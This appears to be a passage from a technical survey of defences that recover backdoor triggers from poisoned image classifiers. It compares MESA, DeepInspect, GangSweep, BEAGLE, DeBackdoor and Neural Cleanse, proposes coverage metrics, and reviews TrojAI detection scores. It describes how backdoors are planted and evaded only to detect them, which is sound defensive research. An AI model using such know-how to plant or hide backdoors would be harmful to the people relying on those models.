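MESA's use of several generators does not solve this problem, because it divides the patches by ASR, not location. Each generator must still cover every cluster in its own level set. A lower threshold may help, since weaker patches that pass 0.5 can connect clusters that are separate at 0.9. The survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) describes a more direct approach, drawing the noise from several nearly separate clusters. It also describes rejecting outputs from regions of noise where the generator changes too quickly. More simply, a defender can discard any patch whose ASR is below the threshold. This removes useless transitional patches, but it cannot recover a cluster the generator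 never produced.

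## Other methods that recover many triggers

Several methods besides MESA recover many triggers. Some also train generators, some repeat a search like Neural Cleanse's and push the results apart, and one group starts from attacks already caught. The methods differ most in what makes their results vary. A method with nothing to favour different patterns may return the same trigger every time.

### Generators with no reward for variety

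Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, trained a trigger generator for a defender who has no clean images. The defender first makes substitute images by model inversion, which changes an image step by step until the network assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. The generator *G* then takes a noise vector *z* and a class *c* and returns a pattern as large as the image, which the defender adds to the substitute images. One generator serves every class, whereas MESA needs new generators for each suspected class. Its loss is

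$$
L=\operatorname{mean}\big[-\log P_c(m+G(z,c))\big]+\gamma_1L_{\text{GAN}}+\gamma_2\max\big(0,\lVert G(z,c)\rVert_1-\text{limit}\big)
$$

where *P*<sub>c</sub> is the probability that the network gives to class *c*. The first term falls as this probability rises. The last term penalises a pattern only if its pixel changes add up to more than a limit. Chen and colleagues chose the weights *γ*<sub>1</sub> and *γ*<sub>2</sub> so that the generated triggers had an ASR of at least 95%. The middle term is supposed to make altered images indistinguishable from the originals, as in a GAN. But the inspected network stands in for the GAN's second network, and it has no output for real or fake, so it is unclear what this term adds.

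This loss does not reward variety. It is an average over the noise, so a generator can minimise it by ignoring the noise and always returning the best pattern for each class, much as MESA's generator did without its entropy term. DeepInspect pushes the generator harder towards a single pattern, because the first term of its loss has no threshold and always favours a higher probability.

Chen and colleagues might not count such a collapse as a failure. They write that the generator learns the probability distribution of triggers, but treat an attack with a fixed white square as a special case in which this distribution is constant. Their distribution describes the attacker's triggers, whereas Qiao and colleagues want to recover every pattern the network responds to. Chen and colleagues also call the generated patterns diverse, but report no measure of how much the patterns differ.

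DeepInspect flagged all five backdoored networks in its tests and none of their clean counterparts. Two of the networks classified faces, and the others classified digits, traffic signs and everyday objects. On traffic-sign networks with white squares of various sizes as triggers, DeepInspect missed none of the triggers, while Neural Cleanse missed three, including the largest (16×16 pixels). Both methods used substitute images in that comparison. With real clean images they performed about equally well, so DeepInspect's advantage may be mainly that it copes better with poor images.

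Chen and colleagues call the method black-box because it needs only the network's confidence scores. However, model inversion and generator training both use gradient descent, which normally requires the weights, and the paper does not explain how to obtain the gradients without them.

Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *GangSweep*, gave the generator a clean image instead of noise. It returns a change *G*(*m*) to add to the image *m*, and the defender trains a separate generator for each class on a small set of validation images. With a weight *w* that changes during training, the loss is

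$$
L=\operatorname*{mean}_m\lVert G(m)\rVert_2+w\,\max\Big(0,\;\max_{i\neq c}P_i(m+G(m))-P_c(m+G(m))\Big)
$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is zero once class *c* has the highest probability.

This generator's output depends only on the input image, and for a planted trigger it hardly varies between images. In one digit classifier, the trigger was a triangle in the bottom right corner. The generator for the target class returned almost the same change for a 2 and a 6, and both changes resembled the triangle. For a class without a backdoor, the changes looked much more random. Zhu and colleagues rely on the consistency of the target-class changes to detect backdoors.

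GangSweep can recover more than one planted trigger. When an attacker stamped a trigger in each bottom corner of the image, GangSweep's output contained both, while Neural Cleanse returned only the one on the right. Zhu and colleagues argue that a GAN learns the whole region of inputs around the target class, and that its loss surface helps the search reach a better minimum.

The size penalty offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the network adds up the evidence from the two corners, so that two patches at half strength work as well as one at full strength. GangSweep penalizes the square root of the summed squares, which is about 29% smaller for the two weak patches than for the single strong one. Neural Cleanse adds up the mask values, so its penalty is the same for both solutions. GangSweep might therefore find both triggers without having learned anything about a distribution.

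Zhu and colleagues report that their defence worked against three attacks on five datasets, with triggers that varied in number, pattern and size.

### Repeated searches that push the results apart

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, produced a short list of different triggers. They stamp a mask *k* and a pattern *t* on the image as Neural Cleanse does, but they search on one clean image at a time. The search only pushes the image out of its correct class and does not specify a target. This avoids a separate search for each class, but the image may end up in a class that has nothing to do with the backdoor. They therefore run three rounds per image and reward each new pattern for differing from the earlier ones. In round *i*, the diversity term is

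$$
L_{\text{div}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\big\lVert k\odot t-k_j\odot t_j\big\rVert_2
$$

where *k*<sub>j</sub> and *t*<sub>j</sub> are the mask and pattern from round *j*. The minus sign lowers the loss as the distance grows.

Distance between pixel values is a crude measure of how much two triggers differ. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, two identical white 3×3 patches in separate places are √54, or about 7.3, apart, while a checkerboard and its inverse in the same place are about 5.2 apart. Moving a patch therefore earns a larger reward than inverting its colours. If a network responds to the same patch anywhere in the image, three rounds could return that patch in three places.

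Hu and colleagues also add a topological term, which favours masks that form one connected shape. Without it, the search often returns scattered pixels. To compute the term, imagine the mask as a landscape whose height at each pixel is the mask value, and lower the water level from the top. Each peak appears as an island at its own height, called its birth *b*, and later joins a taller island at a lower level, called its death *d*. The term adds up the squared differences for every island except the most prominent one, *p*\*:

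$$
L_{\text{topo}}=\sum_{p\neq p^*}(b_p-d_p)^2
$$

For example, take a row of five mask values, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4. The peak at 0.9 is the most prominent and adds nothing to the loss. As the threshold falls, the peak at 0.7 merges with it at 0.2, and the peak at 0.4 merges with them at 0.1. The loss is (0.7 − 0.2)² + (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.34. Training lowers the two smaller peaks and raises the gaps beside them until each small peak disappears or merges with its neighbour. The shape and size of the remaining trigger can still vary. Hu and colleagues report that the search needed about 30 steps with this term and about 50 without it.

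A small classifier then uses the size, shape and strength of each network's recovered triggers to predict whether the network is backdoored. On the first four rounds of TrojAI, each with about 1,000 networks, it had an AUC between 0.87 and 0.92. (The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Neural Cleanse scored between 0.50 and 0.63, but unlike this classifier, it doesn't learn from labelled example networks. Several of the researchers worked on a TrojAI team. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds.

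On the fourth round, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.89 without the topological term and to 0.85 without the diversity term. The second comparison is hard to interpret because the version without the diversity term also ran only one search. Three independent searches from random starts might have recovered much of the drop in AUC. Hu and colleagues therefore show that several candidates are better than one, but not that the diversity term itself helps.

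### Learning from captured attacks

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the defender has already caught some triggered images. It splits each one into an estimate of the original image and an estimate of the trigger, and improves the two estimates in turn. It also uses a small set of clean images and a GAN trained to generate ordinary images. It describes each trigger as either a patch or a transformation of the whole image, such as a colour filter. It then groups similar triggers and summarises each group as distributions over the numbers that describe its triggers.

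This distribution of triggers describes how attackers' triggers vary from one network to another. Unlike the distribution that MESA tries to recover, it contains no information about which other patterns would activate a given backdoor. A network that responds to thousands of patches would contribute only the one its attacker used.

BEAGLE can still use the summary to search other networks by turning it into a loss function for trigger inversion. Cheng and colleagues compared these searches with stamping the captured triggers on images. Each test used 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks.

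| Attack | Neural Cleanse | Captured triggers | Search built by BEAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, all classes | 88% | 60% | 98% |
| Patch, one source class | 53% | 55% | 90% |
| Nashville photo filter | 55% | 83% | 93% |
| Toaster photo filter | 45% | 80% | 88% |
| WaNet | 65% | 58% | 95% |

Each percentage is the share of networks judged correctly. Captured patches and warps did barely better than guessing on other networks, presumably because each attacker chooses a different one. Captured filters did better, since a named photo filter changes the colours in much the same way each time. In a larger evaluation of 2,532 networks and ten attacks, Cheng and colleagues report about 90% accuracy using only ten triggered images per attack.

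### Searching templates with forward passes

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes a defender who can run the network but cannot see its weights or compute gradients. The defender lists general templates for triggers, such as patches, faint overlays and warps, and searches each template by simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a random walk like those used in MCMC, but it accepts worse triggers less often as the search goes on. Accepting them early helps the search escape local optima.

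To measure improvement, Popovic and colleagues replace the ASR with a smooth version:

$$
\text{cASR}=\operatorname*{mean}_{m}\frac{1}{1+e^{-s\,\delta(m)}},\qquad
\delta(m)=P_c-\max_{i\neq c}P_i
$$

Both probabilities are for the image *m* with the trigger on it. Each image contributes more than a half if the target class has the higher probability and less than a half if it has the lower. With a very large *s*, the formula gives the ordinary ASR. The best value in their tests was *s* = 0.6. If *δ* were computed from true probabilities, it could not exceed 1, which would limit the cASR to 65% at that value of *s*. They report values above 99%, so they probably used the network's raw scores instead.

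The search returns one trigger per class and template, so it gives a point estimate. But if the chance of accepting a worse trigger stayed constant instead of falling, a suitable version of the search would be an MCMC sampler, an approach Qiao and colleagues dismissed as impractical. The sampler would draw triggers with higher cASR more often.

The amount of computation looks manageable. Popovic and colleagues used 10,000 steps with 32 images each, or about 320,000 runs of the network per class. One MESA generator needs about 400,000 runs, plus gradient computation. A patch search on a CIFAR-10 network took about a minute per class on one graphics processor. However, sampling the whole set of triggers evenly could take many more steps than optimising for one good trigger. Simulated annealing is also guaranteed to reach the best solution only with enough steps, and nobody knows whether 10,000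 is enough for a given network.

Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on 2,000 networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition whose triggers were patches and faint overlays. DeBackdoor separated the backdoored networks from the clean ones perfectly, except for digit classifiers with patches, where the AUC was 0.9.

Of the methods compared below, only MESA aims to estimate the distribution of working triggers for one network.

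| Method | What the defender supplies | What makes the results differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESA | Weights, clean images, trigger size | An estimate of entropy in the loss | Generators that approximate level sets, with no practical guarantee of coverage |
| DeepInspect | The network | Noise, with no reward for variety | One generator, with no guarantee of coverage |
| GangSweep | Weights, clean images | The input image | One generator per class, with no guarantee of coverage |
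| Hu and colleagues | Weights, clean images | A penalty on similar patterns | A varied list of three per image |
| BEAGLE | Captured attacks, clean images | The choices of different attackers | A distribution of attackers' triggers |
| DeBackdoor | Network outputs, clean images, templates | The class and the template | One trigger per class and template |

### Beyond small fixed patches

Qiao and colleagues tested MESA only on 3×3 patches, and larger ones would make its entropy term harder to estimate. A 10×10 colour patch has 300 numbers, compared with 27 for a 3×3 patch. If a generator covered all such patches evenly, with the same small added noise as before, the mutual information would rise from about 86 to about 956, even further above the bound of about 31 that training could guarantee.

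Larger patches also work on networks without a backdoor. In the digit classifiers that Popovic and colleagues tested, a 10×10 patch could redraw much of a 28×28 image, and the ASR of recovered triggers approached 100% even on clean networks. Most of these triggers were in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and they often turned other digits into an 8. The level set of a large trigger space can therefore consist mostly of patterns unrelated to the backdoor. A defender has to limit the patch size or compare the results with a clean network's.

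If the trigger's size is unknown, MESA could train separate generators for several sizes, but combining them is difficult. A 3×3 patch has 27 numbers and a 4×4 patch has 48, and volumes in spaces of different dimension have no common unit, so the defender would have to decide how probable each size should be. DeepInspect, GangSweep and the method of Hu and colleagues avoid fixing the size by producing a pattern for the whole image and penalising large changes. DeBackdoor changes the patch's size, shape and position as it searches.

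An unknown position can be a problem for MESA even if the size is correct, because its training stamps patches at random positions. If an attacker always used the same corner and the network responded only there, the right patch would work at one of 900 positions, so its average ASR would be about 0.1% and MESA would discard it. The generator could also choose the position, but triggers that work in two corners would then form separate clusters, which MESA's generators cannot cover exactly.

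Restricting the trigger's shape can make these searches much easier. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) searches for a single-coloured polygon, varying its position, shape, colour, size and rotation instead of the colour of every pixel. It reports an AUC of 0.93 on TrojAI networks with polygons or photo filters as triggers. In its experiments, a polygon sometimes activated a backdoor planted with a filter, but the reverse did not happen. A search restricted to one type of trigger may therefore detect a backdoor of another type, although it will not return the original trigger.

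Transparent triggers require a strength as well as a colour for each pixel. The masks of Neural Cleanse and of Hu and colleagues already allow this, and DeBackdoor has a template for faint overlays. But different combinations of strength and colour can look nearly the same. On a black pixel, white at 10% strength looks the same as mid-grey at 20%, and on other dark pixels the difference is slight. A generator rewarded for varied masks and patterns could therefore produce many triggers that barely differ once applied, so the entropy term would have to measure the variety of the altered images instead.

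DeepInspect adds a fixed pattern to every image. This works for faint triggers but not for all opaque ones, because adding the same value to a light pixel and a dark pixel cannot turn both into the same grey.

Triggers that change from image to image need a trigger space made up of rules for altering images. DeBackdoor searches such a space for WaNet, which warps images using a small grid of random shifts. A 4×4 grid has two numbers per point, or 32 in total, slightly more than the 27 in a 3×3 patch. Popovic and colleagues searched grids from 3×3 to 6×6. The average cASR was at least 97.8% on backdoored networks and at most 48.1% on clean ones. MESA's loss requires only a way to apply a trigger and measure its effect, so its generator could in principle output such a grid.

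GangSweep's generator can also produce such triggers, since its output depends on the image. But GangSweep detects a backdoor by how similar the generator's outputs are, so a trigger that differs between images could look like the random changes it finds for a clean class. FeatureRE avoids this problem by searching for the trigger in the network's features.

The defender may not need to know the rule if the network also responds to a fixed pattern. The LIRA attack trains a second network to produce different faint noise for each image. Popovic and colleagues searched networks backdoored this way for a fixed noise pattern. When the attack gave all classes the same target, the patterns they found had an average cASR of 75% on CIFAR-10, 93% on traffic signs and 99% on digits. The same search on clean networks reached at most 16%. These patterns are therefore alternative triggers that work across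 images.

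## Testing whether the distribution has been recovered

A generator can produce only working patches and still miss most of the patterns that activate a backdoor. To check for this, an evaluator needs networks with known triggers and a way to measure what the generator has missed. Qiao and colleagues built a systematic set of test networks for MESA, but they did not measure how much of each level set their generators covered.

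### The 51 triggers

Qiao and colleagues used the running example's setup for their test networks, a ResNet-18 with 1% poisoning and a 3×3 patch at random positions. Planting every possible 3×3 trigger would have required a separate backdoored network for each, so they allowed only black and white pixels, which leaves 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 patterns. They kept only one pattern from each group that can be turned into one another by rotation, flipping or colour inversion, and trained one network for each of the 51 remaining triggers.

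One can derive the number 51 in two steps. A square has eight symmetries: leaving it alone, two quarter turns (left and right), a half turn and four reflections. By a result called Burnside's lemma, the number of groups equals the average number of patterns that a symmetry leaves unchanged. Leaving the square alone changes none of the 512. A quarter turn preserves a pattern only if the four corners match and the four edge pixels match, which gives 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 patterns. A half turn preserves 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, and each reflection preserves 2<sup>6</sup> = 64. The number of groups is therefore

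$$
\frac{512+2\cdot 8+32+4\cdot 64}{8}=102
$$

*A054247*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), also gives a total of 102 groups. Colour inversion then pairs these groups. Each pattern has nine pixels, an odd number, so a pattern and its inverse never have the same number of white pixels. Rotations and reflections do not change that number, so each group is paired with a different group, and the 102 groups become 51. *A182044* (Lambert, 2012) gives the same total.

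Most of the 51 groups have 8 or 16 members, but four have only two, such as the group containing the checkerboard and its inverse. These four groups account for 8% of the test networks but only 1.6% of the 512 patterns, so an average over the 51 networks gives extra weight to very symmetrical triggers.

Testing one trigger per group also assumes that networks generalise from equivalent triggers in equivalent ways, which may not be true. Photographs are usually the right way up, so a network may treat a horizontal stripe differently from a vertical one. Training separate networks on several members of one group would test the assumption, but Qiao and colleagues don't report doing this.

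One NeurIPS reviewer of Qiao and colleagues' paper objected that black-and-white patches are unlike anything in the photographs, and that some target classes may be easier to attack than class 0. The meta-review also included a recommendation to address the choice of triggers and whether the classes are equivalent. Qiao and colleagues answer in the published appendix that attackers often choose unnatural triggers on purpose, and that black-and-white patterns test extreme cases which random colours would almost never produce. For example, a black square requires all 27 of its colour values to be zero.

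They also tested ten patches with random colours on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, where they chose the target classes at random. The CIFAR-10 tests kept class 0 as the target, so the results show the effect of colour fairly directly. The CIFAR-100 tests changed the dataset, the target class and the size of the generator together, so any effect of the target class would be hard to separate from the effects of the other changes.

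All these networks still have the same architecture, trigger size, poison rate and stamping rule. The suite contains no faint overlays, warps, triggers that work on only one class, or attackers who try to evade MESA. It has one network per black-and-white trigger, so it also cannot show how much the level set changes between training runs on the same trigger.

### Validity, inclusion and coverage

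Researchers who evaluate image generators also have to separate quality from variety. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) define precision as the probability that a generated image falls within the range of real images, and recall as the probability that a real image falls within the range of generated ones. They tested StyleGAN, a network that generates photographs of faces, while progressively narrowing the range of its noise. At the narrowest range, the faces were realistic but nearly identical, so precision was high and recall was zero.

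The same distinction applies to triggers. Let *G* be a generator, *β* the threshold of its level set *X*<sub>β</sub>, and *x*<sub>0</sub> the original trigger. An evaluator draws *n* patches *G*(*z*<sub>1</sub>), …, *G*(*z*<sub>n</sub>) and chooses a tolerance *ε*, the distance at which two patches count as the same. Three measures are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{validity}&=\Pr_z\big[\text{ASR}(G(z))>\beta\big]\\
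\text{inclusion}&=1\ \text{if}\ \min_i\lVert G(z_i)-x_0\rVert\le\varepsilon,\ \text{otherwise}\ 0\\
\text{coverage}&=\Pr_{x\ \text{uniform on}\ X_\beta}\Big[\min_i\lVert G(z_i)-x\rVert\le\varepsilon\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Validity corresponds to precision and is the easiest to measure, because a defender can compute the ASR of any patch. Coverage corresponds to recall and is much harder to measure, because nobody starts with a representative sample of the level set. Evaluators of image generators, by contrast, have real photographs to compare with.

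Only an evaluator who knows the original trigger can measure inclusion, which has no counterpart in image generation. Qiao and colleagues write that a model of all valid triggers is guaranteed to cover the original. This is true at a threshold of 0.9, since each of their 51 original triggers had an ASR of at least 92.3%. But a generator can include the original trigger and still miss nearly all the other valid ones. They don't report the distance between the original trigger and the nearest generated patch. Their evidence for inclusion is that the original trigger lost most of its effect after retraining, but this could also happen if the model generalised from other patches.

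The tolerance is hard to choose for colour patches. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, two random patches are typically about 2.1 apart, so at a tolerance of 2.1 a single patch covers roughly half of all random patches. At a tolerance of 0.5, covering all of trigger space would take at least 600 billion patches. The level set of working triggers is smaller than the whole space, but nobody knows by how much.

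### Why plots and average ASR cannot show coverage

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argues that a single score cannot distinguish the ways a generator fails. The average ASR of the generated patches is such a score. A generator that returns the same highly effective patch for every noise vector has a high average ASR, although it covers almost none of the trigger distribution.

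The average does give some information about validity. At a threshold of 0.8, Qiao and colleagues report an average ASR above 94.3% for the true target class on every network. At least 71% of the patches must exceed the threshold to produce this average, even if all of those patches have an ASR of 100% and the rest have exactly 80%. The average doesn't measure coverage, because it leaves out any patches that the generator never produced.

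The two-dimensional plots have the same problem because they show only the generator's own output, so a missed group of triggers leaves no visible gap. Comparing generators with different thresholds does not help if all of them missed the same group. For the checkerboard and two other triggers, Qiao and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that places similar patches close together on a plane. t-SNE can show that the output has several groups, but the sizes of the groups in the plot and the distances between them are unreliable.

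The paper is also unclear about how many patches the plots of different thresholds contain. The main text describes sampling 2,000 patches for the comparison of *α* values, but the appendix gives 128 for the whole figure.

### An exact check with 512 patterns

An evaluator can avoid these difficulties by restricting the trigger space to black-and-white patterns. Coverage then needs no tolerance, because two patterns are either identical or different, and the evaluator can list the whole level set:

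1. Take one backdoored network, a set of held-back images and a fixed random position for the patch on each image.
2. Stamp each of the 512 patterns on the images and measure its ASR.
3. List the patterns whose ASR exceeds the threshold.
4. Train a generator that can produce only black-and-white patterns, without showing it the list.
5. Draw many patterns from the generator and compare them with the list.

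Of the 2,000 images that Qiao and colleagues held back, about 1,800 are not aeroplanes. Testing all 512 patterns on these would take about 920,000 runs of the network, a little over twice as many as training one MESA generator, and would need no gradients. With 1,800 images, an ASR of 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Patterns very close to the threshold could therefore be misclassified, and the evaluator should report how many patterns are that close.

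Step 4 requires a change to MESA. The generator could output nine numbers instead of 27, with a function that pushes each one towards 0 or 1 during training. After training, the evaluator would round the numbers to black or white and measure the ASR of the rounded patterns. The existing colour generators would not work because exact black-and-white patterns occupy no volume in the space of colour patches, so even a generator that covered this space perfectly would almost never produce one.

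The following example uses invented counts. Suppose the planted trigger is the checkerboard and 80 of the 512 patterns have an ASR above 90%. Of these, 48 resemble the checkerboard and 32 resemble its inverse. The evaluator draws 10,000 patterns from each of three generators.

| Invented results | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws above the threshold | 9,700 | 9,000 | 9,600 |
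| Different working patterns | 48 | 76 | 72 |
| Validity | 97% | 90% | 96% |
| Original trigger included | yes | yes | no |
| Coverage | 60% | 95% | 90% |

Generator A has the highest validity and includes the original trigger, but it misses every pattern that resembles the inverse. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) calls this mode dropping, which lowers recall but not precision. Generator B finds nearly all the working patterns, and a defender can discard the 10% of its draws that fail. Generator C covers 90% of the list but misses the pattern the attacker would use.

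Coverage ignores how often each pattern appears. Suppose a fourth generator finds all 80 patterns but returns one of them in half of its draws and divides the other half evenly among the remaining 79. Its coverage is 100%, but its effective number of patterns, which is *e* raised to the power of its entropy, is only about 18, compared with 80 for an even generator. The evaluator can calculate this entropy directly from the counts and compare it with the estimate from MESA's statistics network.

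The number of draws also limits coverage. Qiao and colleagues used ten triggers when they retrained a network with a mixture of generators. Ten draws can cover at most 12.5% of a list of 80 triggers, however good the generators are.

This check would be easier for MESA than its usual task. An even distribution over 80 patterns has an entropy of 4.4, far below the maximum of about 31 for which the number of training samples allows a guaranteed estimate. Good coverage of the patterns would not show that MESA also covers colour patches well, but poor coverage would be a warning if the evaluator could rule out the change to the generator's output as the cause.

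### Beyond black and white

The exact check is also feasible for 4×4 black-and-white patterns. There are 65,536 of them, and testing them all on 1,800 images would take about 118 million runs. Planting them would take much more computation, because each of the 4,324 groups Lambert gives at this size would need its own network. For 3×3 patches with eight colours per pixel, there are already 134 million patterns to test.

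For full-colour patches, an evaluator would have to estimate coverage using a sample of the level set that does not come from the generator under test. The random walks of Webb and colleagues could supply this sample if they reached every cluster. The evaluator could then use the method of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, who draw a sphere around each generated image, just large enough to reach the third-nearest other generated image. A real image counts as covered if it lies inside any sphere. They compare images by a trained classifier's features, but nine-pixel patches are simple enough to compare by colour.

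A single stray patch can make this method overestimate coverage. Suppose a generator produces only patches close to the checkerboard, except for one that lies slightly nearer to the inverse than to the checkerboard. The stray patch's neighbours are all near the checkerboard, so its sphere must be large enough to reach them. The sphere therefore also contains the inverse, and the method counts the inverse as covered even though the generator never produced it. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) reports that the method is sensitive to outliers and fails to detect some cases of mode dropping, and proposes replacement measures.

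### What published evaluations measure

Qiao and colleagues started from the same 512 patterns when they chose their triggers, but they report no enumeration or other measure of coverage. Such a check is also hard to find in later work. Sun and colleagues compare their alternative triggers with earlier work on trigger distributions, but the comparison measures how efficiently each method produces effective triggers. *CEPA* (2024), another trigger inversion method, compares a recovered trigger with the original by eye and finds that it is in the same place but looks different. According to *Lilith*, it is unclear how to model and evaluate a network's response to triggers that were not in its training data.

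Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences. None of the metrics they list measures coverage, the share of working triggers that a method has found. The metrics cover accuracy and ASR, backdoor detection, and running time. Precision and recall are on the list, but they describe how well a detector identifies backdoors. In their 2026 paper on alternative triggers, Abad and colleagues add that most evaluations of defences measure only the ASR of the known trigger, and so rely on the assumption that suppressing it removes the backdoor.

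The 2025 review also found that evaluators use a narrow range of tests. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although the review is inconsistent about whether these papers also used other datasets. Fixed patches and Blend were the most common attacks. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. MESA's evaluation also used small images and fixed patches but, unlike most of those reviewed, included no adaptive attacker.

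Results from such tests may not carry over to harder ones. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments for the review. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only one of the defences they compared brought the ASR close to zero while keeping accuracy high. However, they used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several perform worse than they could have.

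They also repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times. Accuracy on clean images was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied considerably for more than half of them. Coverage could vary too, because both the backdoored network and the generator depend on random choices in training. An evaluator would therefore need to repeat the enumeration on several networks with the same trigger, and train several generators on each.

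## Deciding whether a model has a backdoor

A trigger search returns a pattern for every class, even on a clean network, so the defender needs a rule for deciding when a pattern is suspicious. Neural Cleanse fixes the ASR that a pattern must reach and compares how large it has to be for each class. MESA fixes the size of the pattern and compares the ASRs.

### An unusually small trigger

Neural Cleanse first finds a mask size *s*<sub>c</sub> for each class *c*. Wang and colleagues then measure how far each size lies from the median of all classes, in units of the typical distance:

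$$
\text{index}_c=\frac{|s_c-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}},\qquad
\text{MAD}=\operatorname*{median}_{c}\,|s_c-\operatorname{median}(s)|
$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation. For normally distributed values, multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, since a very large mask only means that the class is hard to reach.

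The following sizes are invented. The median is 76, the MAD is 9, and the denominator is therefore 13.3.

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 8 | 62 | 68 | 70 | 74 | 78 | 80 | 86 | 90 | 98 |
| Distance from median | 68 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 22 |
| Index | 5.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

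Only class 0 stands out. The test would have flagged any mask below about 49 pixels here, so a trigger that needs 55 pixels would go undetected. An index based on the mean and standard deviation would give class 0 a score of only 2.7. With ten classes, no score on that index could exceed 3, because an extreme value also raises the standard deviation.

All six backdoored networks that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts, only five because two backdoored networks share one, stayed below 2. Wang and colleagues write that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. But the test checks every class, and each check can raise a false alarm. If the trigger sizes for ten clean classes followed a normal distribution, at least one would fall that far below the median about 21% of the time.

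Real mask sizes don't follow this distribution closely. For a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the distribution predicts about 29 false alarms. The backdoored version had 23, while the clean version had none. Wang and colleagues attribute the 23 false alarms to those classes being more vulnerable than the rest, but this doesn't explain why none of them stood out in the clean version.

The rule also depends on most classes being clean. If classes 0 to 3 in the example all had backdoors, with masks of 8 to 11 pixels, the test would still flag all four. If a fifth class had a backdoor, with a mask of 12 pixels, the median would drop to 45, halfway between the two groups, and every backdoored class would have an index of 0.7 or less, too low for the test to flag. Wang and colleagues could detect up to 3 backdoored classes out of 10 in a digit classifier and about 8 out of 43 in a traffic-sign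 classifier. Even beyond the traffic-sign limit, the searches found a smaller mask for every backdoored class than for any clean one, so a person looking at the sizes could have noticed the two groups.

The test can never flag anything in a network with only two classes, such as a malware detector that labels files as safe or malicious. The two sizes are equally far from their median, so each always has an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67.

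### A high success rate at a fixed size

In MESA, Qiao and colleagues train a generator for each class and flag the class if the generated patches' attack success rate (ASR) exceeds a threshold. The defender sets this threshold according to how sensitive the test needs to be. Because the rule does not compare classes with each other, it could flag every class of a network, or one class out of two.

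In 51 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the average attack success rate was above 94.3% for the true target class and below 5.8% for the others, so any threshold between these values would have identified the target class without error.

This shows that MESA can find the target class of a backdoored network, but not how often it would flag a clean one, because Qiao and colleagues tested no clean networks. Their 459 negative results all come from the other nine classes of the 51 backdoored networks. These results are also not fully independent, since all 51 networks started from the same trained ResNet-18 and differ only by ten further passes of training.

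Class 0 (aeroplane) was the target in all 51 networks, so it never served as a negative. If small patches could push images into that class without any backdoor, this experiment would not have revealed it. The backdoor might also make the other classes harder to reach, because a patch that resembles the trigger sends images to class 0. Running MESA on the original clean ResNet-18 would address both concerns and require ten generators beyond the experiment's 510.

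The published rule flags a class if MESA finds a trigger with a high ASR, but the published numbers are averages over many triggers. An average of 5.8% could therefore include a few patches that work well. This is unlikely only if the generator produces such patches during training, because the loss then pushes it strongly towards them.

The right threshold also depends on the patch size. Large patches can act as triggers even on clean networks, as Popovic and his co-authors found with digit classifiers, so a threshold that suits 3×3 patches may flag every class when the patch is 10×10.

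### Results in the TrojAI programme

IARPA's TrojAI programme provides a much larger test that includes clean networks. In each detection round, the US standards agency NIST kept a set of clean and backdoored models on its servers. Research teams submitted programs that estimated the probability *p* that each model had a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues report two scores, the AUC and the cross-entropy. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The cross-entropy averages −log *p* over the backdoored models and −log(1 − *p*) over the clean ones, where *p* is the probability the detector gives that a model has a backdoor. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. For a clean model, the loss is 2.3 if the detector answers 90% and 6.9 if it answers 99.9%. Early detectors often ranked models well but gave badly calibrated probabilities, which teams spent considerable time correcting.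 The programme eventually made AUC its main score.

The table gives AUC, then cross-entropy, for the three teams whose trigger inversion results appear in the final report. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
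| Images, February 2021 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
| Text, five rounds, 2021–22 | 0.92–0.94 / 0.26–0.33 | 0.85 / 0.48 (one round) | 0.75–0.95 / 0.31–0.79 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 / 0.17 | – | – |
| Images, September 2022 | – | 0.86 / 0.48 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 / 0.28 | – | – |
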